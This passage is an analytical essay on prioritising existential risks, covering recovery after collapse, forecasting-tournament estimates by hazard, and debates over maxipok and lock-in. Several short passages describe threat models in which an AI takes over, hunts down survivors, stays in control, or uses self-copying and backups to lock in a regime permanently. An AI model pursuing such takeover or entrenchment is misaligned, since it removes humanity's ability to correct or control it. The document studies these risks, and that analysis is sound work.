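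### Whether the survivors would die out

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (Rodriguez, 2020) is the most detailed work on survival after a collapse. Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and effective government, for more than six months. She then asks, for each of three cases, whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

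Rodriguez considers three scenarios. In the first, half of humanity dies but roads, power lines and the climate are unharmed. She doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed, though several disagreed. Even if it did collapse everywhere, she considers extinction exceedingly unlikely. In the second, 90% die in a disaster that also wrecks infrastructure and cools the climate, leaving 800 million people. She calls extinction very unlikely in this case. One commenter thought her estimate, which the commenter gave as 1% to 10%, was too high. About as many people were alive in 1750, and some major crops now yield several times as much as they did then. In the third, 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people, and she calls extinction fairly unlikely.

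She has three main reasons for optimism. Survivors could live for a time on the food and fuel left behind, which would last longer the fewer they were. Between one and two billion people already farm for subsistence, so many would know how to feed themselves. And survivors would be scattered over places that the disaster had affected differently. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

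0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same chance of failure, it would be 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups that large would fail so often. The independence assumption carries much of the weight here. A long nuclear winter or a persistent disease would threaten many groups at once, and she acknowledges that such links would make her figures too low. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

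These estimates cover only a small part of q. Rodriguez deliberately left out permanent stagnation, dystopias and later disasters, which are most of the routes that worried Beckstead. She discussed the slower routes in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), and guessed that regaining today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at most, because survivors would know what was possible and could take old machines apart to learn how they worked. Humans lived through at least 100,000 years of natural hazards with much simpler tools, so such hazards would be unlikely to wipe out the survivors in the meantime.

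Some of the interview's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Rodriguez was struck by how quickly Hiroshima recovered, with trains running again within about two days even though the bomb had destroyed or badly damaged most of the city. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, and a worldwide collapse would leave no intact country to send help. She also estimated that the population could recover from a 90% loss in 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at the rate of a farming society. Even the farming-society rate she used is nearly 1% a year, far above the average before industrialisation. At a tenth of the farming-society rate, recovery would take about 2,400 years.

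The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill reached a similarly hopeful conclusion in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on the moral importance of the long-term future. He puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of humanity. A 97% chance of recovery would put q at 3%, which is still enough to support the dual focus in the example, where the threshold is 2%. The main difficulty for the dual focus is that his estimate is for a disaster far worse than the typical Level 1 event. Recovery should be much more likely after a disaster that killed 10% of humanity.

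### Why recovery may not be enough

Survivors who regain modern technology also regain the ability to destroy themselves. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that research on collapse has neglected what happens next. Arepo writes under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Arepo counts the outcome as a success only if humanity spreads to other stars and remains there for much of the time that the universe is habitable.

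To get that far, a civilisation must survive its time of perils, which here lasts until it can settle other stars. If the annual risk of a civilisation-ending disaster is r and the period lasts N years, the chance of getting through is (1 − r)ᴺ. If the annual risk is 0.3% and the period lasts 155 years from the first nuclear bombs in 1945, about 75 years remain, and today's civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving them. A successor would have to survive the full 155 years, and perhaps longer, because earlier people would have used the most accessible oil and ores. Arepo multiplies N by a "friction" factor to represent this possible delay.

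| Friction | Years of danger for the successor | Chance of success | Loss, as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 63% | 21% |
| 1.4 | 219 | 52% | 35% |
| 4 | 620 | 16% | 81% |
| 16 | 2,480 | Below 0.1% | Over 99% |

The last column assumes survivors are certain to recover and compares their chance of success with today's 80%. The top row, which adds no friction to Arepo's formula, shows a loss of about a fifth even if resources are as plentiful as before. That loss comes entirely from repeating the eighty years humanity has already survived.

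The friction factor is largely guesswork. Arepo bases it loosely on how much energy different fuels return for the energy spent obtaining them, and doubts that anyone can estimate it even to within orders of magnitude. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that survivors might have an easier time than their ancestors because they could salvage refined metal from the ruins. Arepo replies that much of it would corrode within about 500 years, and that later civilisations couldn't count on the same supply. A commenter on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* made another good objection, that scarce resources might make recovery difficult but don't explain why a civilisation that had already recovered would then fail. The assumption of a constant annual risk is also questionable, since people who grew up among the ruins might be more careful.

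Even under the mildest assumptions in Arepo's tables, an annual risk of 0.1% and a friction of 1.4, a collapse is about an eighth as bad as extinction. That is well above the 2% break-even point, but a Level 1 event need not cause a collapse. If one in ten did, collapse would add about 1.2% to q. If one in a hundred did, it would add about 0.12%, and direct extinction would be the larger concern in the example. The chance that a bounded catastrophe causes a global collapse, which Rodriguez's experts disagreed about, therefore matters as much as the chance of recovering from one.

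MacAskill has since described another way a catastrophe could cause a permanent loss, even if humanity fully recovers. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, which carried a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and then a war sets technology back by a century or more. The survivors rebuild and have to develop the same AI again. If the risk is still 10%, q for that war is 10% even though recovery was certain. If the war came before the first attempt, humanity would have had to face the danger anyway, so only a change in the risk would count towards q. The argument also assumes that the outcomes of the two attempts are independent. If the problem is either easy or hard, and nobody yet knows which, success the first time is good evidence that a second attempt would succeed too.

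| Source | Disaster considered | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell (Beckstead) | Hundreds of millions dead | Recovery more likely than not, with no figure | Poor understanding of progress, and possible routes to failure |
| Rodriguez | 50% to 99.99% dead | Direct extinction from "exceedingly" to "fairly" unlikely | Case studies, interviews and rough calculations |
| MacAskill | 99.9% dead | Well under a 5% chance of never regaining today's technology | Personal judgement, following his book's study of collapse |
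| Arepo | Collapse of civilisation | From about an eighth of the loss from extinction to nearly all of it | Formula with assumed risks and resource costs |

Rodriguez and MacAskill give hopeful estimates of whether people would survive and rebuild, while Arepo gives a pessimistic estimate of whether they would go on to settle the stars. Someone could accept all three estimates without contradiction.

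Some people doubt that any lesser catastrophe would have lasting effects. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, argues that the effects of most actions fade over years or centuries, whereas preventing extinction matters indefinitely. If the damage from a disaster fades in the same way, q is close to zero. She adds that she may have trusted this intuition too much. In the comments on her post, Arepo replies that nobody can assess the harm from lesser catastrophes precisely, but that this is no reason to treat it as negligible.

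In the same discussion, MacAskill thinks that if a biological catastrophe killed every human, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. Extinction would then destroy only part of the future's value. If that species recovered half of what humanity lost, the break-even value of q in the example would fall from 2% to 1%.

### Whether extinction is more neglected

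Shulman, who had reviewed a draft of Beckstead's post and largely agreed with it, objected in the comments that the total size of a risk doesn't determine where extra money does the most good. Governments and other institutions mostly don't give extinction the added weight that its long-term harm deserves. He noted that there was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter or the most extreme climate scenarios. Extra money might therefore do the most good in work on the extinction-level part of each hazard.

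Suppose the two terms of the formula are equal, and the world spends $100 million a year on preventing bounded catastrophes and $10 million on preventing extinction. An extra dollar then raises spending on extinction by ten times as large a percentage. If the problems are equally tractable, that dollar does ten times as much good there. To offset this, q would have to be 20% instead of 2%.

Beckstead replied that people who favoured a Level 2 focus had usually argued that extinction was important, not that it was neglected. He thought the two levels were about equally neglected. Engineered pandemics received little attention whether they threatened to kill millions or everybody. Nuclear winter received less attention than other parts of nuclear policy, but the main way to prevent the worst case was to prevent a war between the United States and Russia, and governments and donors already spent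 a good deal on that. He found Shulman's point most convincing for disaster shelters, though his own earlier research had suggested that building more of them would add little to humanity's chances.

Shulman accepted that neglectedness was only one factor among several, and that refuges already had funding for other reasons. Neither of them gave spending figures. Much spending, such as on better laboratory safety procedures, also reduces both risks at once and can't be assigned to one or the other. Shulman's argument is most useful for projects that would help only in an extinction-level disaster, because a planner can at least check whether anyone else is funding them.

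## How the ranking of hazards depends on the outcome counted

Beckstead and Shulman made their argument about catastrophes in general, but a planner has to choose between particular hazards. Applying the formula e + c × q to a hazard requires forecasts of both the chance that it kills everyone and the chance that it causes a catastrophe with survivors. Few studies have asked the same people for both forecasts.

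The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, did so in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams, and then revised their numbers. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, as the institute and Rose Hadshar explain in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*

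In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, which is close to literal extinction because, on Rodriguez's estimates, so few survivors would probably die out. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

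The organisers handled pandemics differently because they feared that written arguments about deadly pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered surveys before and after the tournament without giving reasons, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, along with 73 superforecasters. The nuclear figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, include forecasts from 13 nuclear experts. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

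For climate change, the closest equivalent comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Tamay (2021) collected its forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and later updated them. Metaculus used almost the same definition of catastrophe, but its "near extinction" required only that 95% of humanity die within 25 years, which would leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
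|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Engineered pandemic | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Natural pandemic | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 |
| Natural pandemic | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
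| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 15 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | Metaculus, June 2022 | 0.51% | 0.01% (near extinction) | 51 |

The ratio is the forecasters' probability of catastrophe divided by their probability of extinction. It is high for hazards that could kill many people but would probably leave some alive. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands would be unlikely targets. Scott Alexander, reviewing the tournament in *The Extinction Tournament*, suggests that participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Sceptics in the tournament argued that an AI system would gain little from killing millions of people in remote places who pose no threat to it.

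Older estimates show a similar difference between AI and nuclear war, rating nuclear war more likely to kill a billion people but AI more likely to cause human extinction. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave nuclear wars a 10% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction. For superintelligent AI, both figures were 5%. A billion deaths would then have been about 15% of humanity, which is not far from the tournament's threshold.

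In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% each from nuclear war and climate change, and 0.01% from natural pandemics. His estimate for nuclear war is lower than the 0.55% that the tournament's experts gave for extinction alone, even though his category also includes permanent losses that leave people alive.

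### Ranking the hazards

Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can rank hazards by the chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction can rank them by the chance of extinction. Anyone who fears permanent loss, whether through extinction or through a catastrophe with no recovery, needs to rank them by e + c × q, where e is the chance of extinction, c is the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, and q is the chance that humanity never recovers from such a catastrophe.

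The tournament's catastrophe figures can't serve directly as c, because an event that kills everyone also kills more than 10%. The extinction figure has to come off first, assuming that any extinction would involve that many deaths within five years. For AI, the superforecasters' c is 2.13% − 0.38%, or 1.75%. If q is 10%, the total long-term risk is

0.38% + (1.75% × 0.1) ≈ 0.56%

The same calculation for every hazard gives these rankings:

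| Forecasters and rank | Catastrophe | Extinction | e + c × q, with q at 1% | e + c × q, with q at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1st | Nuclear (4%) | AI (0.38%) | AI (0.40%) | AI (0.56%) |
| 2nd | AI (2.13%) | Nuclear (0.074%) | Nuclear (0.11%) | Nuclear (0.47%) |
| 3rd | Natural pandemic (1%) | Engineered pandemic (0.01%) | Engineered pandemic (0.018%) | Natural pandemic (0.10%) |
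| 4th | Engineered pandemic (0.8%) | Natural pandemic (0.0018%) | Natural pandemic (0.012%) | Engineered pandemic (0.089%) |
| Experts, 1st | AI (12%) | AI (3%) | AI (3.1%) | AI (3.9%) |
| 2nd | Nuclear (8%) | Engineered pandemic (1%) | Engineered pandemic (1.02%) | Nuclear (1.3%) |
| 3rd | Engineered pandemic (3%) | Nuclear (0.55%) | Nuclear (0.62%) | Engineered pandemic (1.2%) |
| 4th | Natural pandemic (0.85%) | Natural pandemic (0.01%) | Natural pandemic (0.018%) | Natural pandemic (0.09%) |

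On the experts' figures, AI ranks first and natural pandemics last however the outcomes are counted. Engineered pandemics rank above nuclear war on extinction, but nuclear war overtakes them once q passes about 8%. The domain experts' median estimates for extinction are 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, which doesn't fit Williams's statement that every group thought biological risk the least likely of the human-made hazards to cause extinction.

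The superforecasters disagreed with the experts about which hazard ranks first. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Adding the chance of non-recovery to the chance of extinction narrows AI's lead, and nuclear war returns to first place if q is above about 14%. The two kinds of pandemic swap places at a q of about 4%, though the gap between them is small either way. Combined into a single biological hazard, they would rank third in all four columns.

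Based only on the June 2022 Metaculus figures, climate change ranks below AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war on all four measures. By September 2023, its forecast chances of causing catastrophe and near extinction both rounded to 0.00%. The tournament's methods differ too much from Metaculus's to rank climate change more precisely.

These rankings use the same q for every hazard, which is probably wrong. A nuclear war would destroy cities and power stations, while a pandemic would leave them standing. If q is 10% for a nuclear catastrophe and 1% for an AI catastrophe, nuclear war ranks first on the superforecasters' figures, at 0.47% compared with 0.40% for AI. If AI systems that had killed a tenth of humanity were likely to stay in control, q would instead be much higher for AI.

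Beckstead's exception for AI holds up well. On the superforecasters' figures, q would have to reach 22% before AI catastrophes with survivors contributed as much long-term risk as direct extinction by AI. The threshold is only 2% for nuclear war and 0.2% for natural pandemics. A planner who worries about nuclear war for the sake of the long-term future therefore has good reason to care about recovery, even if q is small. On the experts' figures, the thresholds are higher, at about 7% for nuclear war and 50% for engineered pandemics.

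### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts and superforecasters disagree more about extinction than about catastrophe. The nuclear experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction is more than seven times as high. For engineered pandemics, the ratio rises from about 4 for catastrophe to 100 for extinction. For AI, it is already nearly 6 for catastrophe and rises to 8 for extinction.

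The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the nuclear gap may have more to do with the effects of nuclear winter than with the chance of war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one at all. Nobody can test models of nuclear winter without a war. Participants also noticed that many nuclear winter researchers have campaigned for arms control, though they couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the models or the other way round.

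The disagreement between domain experts and superforecasters matters more to someone who treats the risk as human extinction. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers of new technology. The domain experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of death 18 times as high as the superforecasters', and an annual risk of extinction 143 times as high. Clancy found that the difference in deaths hardly affected his answer, because both groups thought the risk too low to cancel out the benefits of science. The difference in extinction risk could reverse his answer for anyone who puts a high value on the long-term future.

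Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well on these questions overall. A planner therefore has no good reason to dismiss either group, but their similar accuracy so far is weak evidence about which is better at predicting extinction.

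The experts may also not be typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed through months of debate about extinction were probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

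Some evidence from the tournament supports lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. In the top fifth on that measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% in the full groups. But only five AI experts were in that top fifth. Superforecasters also scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar and the institute think this may only show that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

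### Why the small probabilities are fragile

People find it hard to say what they mean by a very small probability. The institute also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of rare events. An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who had either thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a hundredth of the effect would change the order of the hazards in the extinction column.

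Medians also hide large differences between individual forecasters, both in how likely they think extinction is and in which hazard they consider worse. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examined the forecasts of everyone in the tournament, excluding answers of exactly zero. The lowest remaining forecast for AI works out at about a 1 in 100 billion chance of extinction by 2100. At the fifth percentile, near the optimistic end, the forecast annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is more than seven times that from AI, whereas the median forecasts put the risk from AI higher.

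Between the two pathogen surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell tenfold, to 0.01%, while their estimate for catastrophe changed much less. A tenfold revision would be extraordinary for a common event but is unremarkable for a probability this small. At the earlier estimate, engineered pandemics would rank roughly level with nuclear war as an extinction risk.

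Estimates for more familiar outcomes can also look inconsistent. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 1.83% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. A later study, *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, asked 41 superforecasters and 110 experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The superforecasters' median was 1%, about half the earlier estimate for the larger disaster. Any war that killed 800 million people would also meet the lower threshold, so the smaller disaster should be more likely, and the five-year difference in deadlines hardly explains the gap. The experts put the chance at 5%, which is consistent with the 3.4% that the tournament's nuclear experts gave for the larger disaster by 2050.

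Past events help forecasters estimate the risk of small disasters much more than large ones. Natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity have happened often enough for tournament teams to estimate a rate, most commonly 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of more than 20% by 2100. Superforecasters reduced this to 3.63% and biorisk experts to 8.14%, mostly because of better medicine and public health. For a pandemic that kills everyone, the historical rate is zero, so forecasters have to decide how far to extrapolate. Nuclear forecasters had the same difficulty. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, some counted no catastrophes, and others tried to estimate how close Cold War false alarms had come to causing a war. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

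The AI forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while a leak soon put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023, and that of near extinction rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if machines that could cheaply replace human labour existed by 2070. Faster progress alone would therefore not bring their estimate up to the experts' 3%.

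Progress in AI affects the forecasts for pandemics too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The epidemic they considered is much smaller than what the tournament counted as a catastrophe, so these figures can't replace the ones in the table. But they suggest that the 2022 forecasts for engineered pandemics might be different if made now.

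AI's first place for extinction is the most secure of the rankings. AI ranks first by a large margin in both groups' medians and on Metaculus. The order of nuclear war and engineered pandemics is much less secure. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

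### Slow and compound risks

Karin Kuhlemann made a different criticism in a 2019 paper, that this way of ranking hazards favours sudden ones. She called catastrophic risks "sexy" if they start suddenly, involve striking technology and fall neatly within an academic discipline, and "unsexy" if they build up gradually through the behaviour of very many people and belong to no single discipline. Her main example of an unsexy risk was overpopulation. She argued that researchers neglect such risks for bad reasons, and questioned whether existential risks are so much more urgent than other global catastrophes.

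The tournament's definitions illustrate her point. Suppose failed harvests and heat killed 30 million people a year for thirty years. That would be 900 million deaths, more than a tenth of humanity, but no more than 150 million would die in any five years, so this would not count as a catastrophe. The Black Death might not count either, because it took longer than five years. Climate change's low rank on Metaculus may therefore be partly due to the five-year limit, which both sets of forecasts share.

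Treating each hazard separately also makes combinations hard to see. A drought might help to start a war, or an AI system might help someone to make a pathogen, and forecasters would have to decide which hazard to blame. The superforecasters' chances of extinction from AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and other natural events add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% median they gave when the institute asked about extinction from any cause. The gap may mean little, since medians needn't add up and the 1% looks like a round number, but it may also mean that people who study hazards one at a time are missing much of the danger.

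*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the field more broadly. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had both helped to build the approach they were criticising. They call this approach techno-utopian because it values the future mainly for the vast number of happy, technologically enhanced beings who might live in it. They argue that its risk categories are arbitrary, that it leaves out methods other fields use to assess risk, and that its technical-sounding definitions contain hidden moral assumptions.

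Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Both nuclear extinction in the near future and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress meet that definition. Most people would think these outcomes very different, and a researcher who puts them in the same category has made a moral judgement before estimating any probabilities. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to give the public more say over what counts as a good future.

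The objection also applies to e + c × q, which counts a permanent failure to recover as equal to extinction and gives no weight to deaths in a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. The catastrophe column, where the superforecasters put nuclear war above AI, is the better guide for anyone who thinks those deaths are most of what matters. The objection is a reason to state the assumption and show more than one ranking, but it doesn't show that the extinction ranking is wrong for people who put a high value on future generations.

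A common reply to Kuhlemann is that slow problems already receive more attention. Climate change has treaties, government departments and thousands of scientists, whereas Shulman complained that institutions give extinction little extra weight. The tournament results offer some support for this reply. In the final survey, superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, but to AI when adding $10,000 or 100 researchers to existing efforts. Hadshar and the institute suggest that the superforecasters may have thought AI was underfunded relative to its risk.

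The reply is more convincing about climate change than about compound risks. Spending on emissions cuts does little to prepare for a war that begins during a famine, and an expert on war or famine could reasonably regard the combination as someone else's job.

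## Permanent losses that leave people alive

The formula e + c × q counts a permanent loss only if it begins with mass death. A world tyranny that came to power quietly would add nothing to e or c, and neither would an AI takeover that left almost everyone alive. Including them takes a third term:

long-term loss = e + (c × q) + (p × s)

A permanent loss without mass death can be weighed by multiplying its chance, p, by the share of the future's value that it destroys, s. A 4% chance of a regime that permanently halves the value of the future counts as much as a 2% chance of extinction. Such a regime fits neither the extinction framing nor the recoverable-catastrophe framing, because both start from the number of deaths.

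### Bostrom's rule and the assumption behind it

Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers the worst of these losses. He also proposed maxipok, the rule that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that this rule is too narrow, even for people who care mainly about the long-term future. If a catastrophe must destroy half of the future's value to count as existential, a threshold Greaves allows, then a lock-in that permanently destroys 40% of it is an OK outcome, and maxipok gives no reason to prevent it.

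MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe itself worth zero. Compared with doing nothing, the action gains

(new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

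They imagine a time when small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable from then on. If the future without the government is worth 100, the first part of the formula is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The net effect is −4, yet following maxipok would mean creating the government. It would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

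Maxipok is reliable only if the second part of the formula is always small. It would be small if possible futures were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, with hardly anything in between, and if no action could move them into the gap. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy.

Bostrom suggested one defence of this assumption, which is that any sufficiently good civilisation will converge on the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. People rich enough to satisfy their selfish desires might spend the rest of their wealth on moral causes, but those causes could be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

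Another defence is that value has an upper limit. A world of a hundred billion happy, free people seems to have much of the value that any future could have, so perhaps nearly every future in which humanity survives comes close to that limit. But there is no obvious limit to how bad suffering could make a future. If there is none, then with about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of a universe filled with suffering would make survival bad on average, much as in Parfit's Absurd Conclusion. Someone who accepted this reasoning would have a reason to promote extinction.

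Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, in which case only a future devoted to that use would be worth much. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether this is true, but they think Dichotomy would fail even if it were.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their first reason is that different groups may share the future. Suppose one group puts its territory to the best possible use and the others produce almost nothing of value. If that group controls 30% of the reachable stars, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and if it controls 31%, about 31%. The group's share could be any size, so futures can fall anywhere in the supposed gap. People could also increase that share slightly by giving better values more influence before space settlement begins, which would improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe.

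A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this works best if there are only a few groups. If thousands of groups settled space, their differences might average out, and nobody could do much to shift the average. Most futures would then be about equally good, and the priority would again be to survive until settlement.

The other general argument is that nobody knows which theory of value is right. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a theory on which the future has either full value or none and one on which its value varies smoothly. A reform that would improve the future by 5% on the smooth theory and do nothing on the other is worth 2.5% of the future's value, compared with 1% for cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

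This comparison assumes that the stakes are equal on both theories. If the best future on the all-or-nothing theory is a thousand times better than on the other, the cut in extinction risk is worth about 200 times as much as the reform. MacAskill and Assadi answer that philosophers have no agreed way to compare value across theories, and that such comparisons can escalate without limit. A theory with stakes a hundred thousand times higher would outweigh the all-or-nothing theory unless it were correspondingly less likely, and one with stakes ten billion times higher could outweigh that theory in turn. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't establish that the stakes are equal.

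### Whether anything except extinction lasts

Hutchinson doubts that anything except preventing extinction has lasting effects, which offers another way to defend maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would instead support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that the civilisation humans began survives in some form. That rule gives little reason to work on AI alignment, as does the aim of merely keeping Earth-originating intelligence in existence.

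They also reject the doubt itself, arguing that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. One way it could happen is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but an AGI enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload an old version to check that its goals hadn't drifted. Another is through the settlement of space. If distance makes star systems much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to settle them may hold them indefinitely. Even a short-lived regime could influence either process. For example, a dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire AGI during those twenty years.

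Hutchinson objects that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that AI should bring a lot of it quickly. She also expects later, faster space probes to overtake the first ones. In the comments on her post, Ben Millwood replied that extinction is less special than it looks. As in Thorstad's model, preventing extinction has a huge long-term effect only if the risk later falls, and people who expect that usually appeal to space settlement. But the distances that would protect humanity could also protect a society's institutions and ideas. Millwood grants that someone could reasonably think survival is easier to make permanent than anything else, but says they would need to argue for it.

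### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and one case where it gives bad advice doesn't refute it. To replace it, critics would have to show that people would do better by following another rule. This reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them.

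Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

The objection is partly fair. As a replacement for maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but this gives planners a long list with no order of priority. Still, a rule of thumb is dangerous if its exceptions cluster around the biggest decisions. Whether to make the world safer by centralising power is a big decision, and maxipok is most likely to fail there.

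### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Muehlhauser thought AI was the hazard most likely to kill everyone, because it could seek out survivors. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* claims that catastrophes involving AI are far harder to recover from than others. Shulman distinguished the end of humans from the end of technological civilisation, which complicates Muehlhauser's view. A pandemic that killed every human would end both, but an AI that did so could keep technology going. So even if AI is the hazard most likely to end humanity, it may be the least likely to end technological civilisation.

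MacAskill's estimates reflect the same distinction. In the comments on Hutchinson's post, he puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%, or somewhat lower if the effect has to be predictable.

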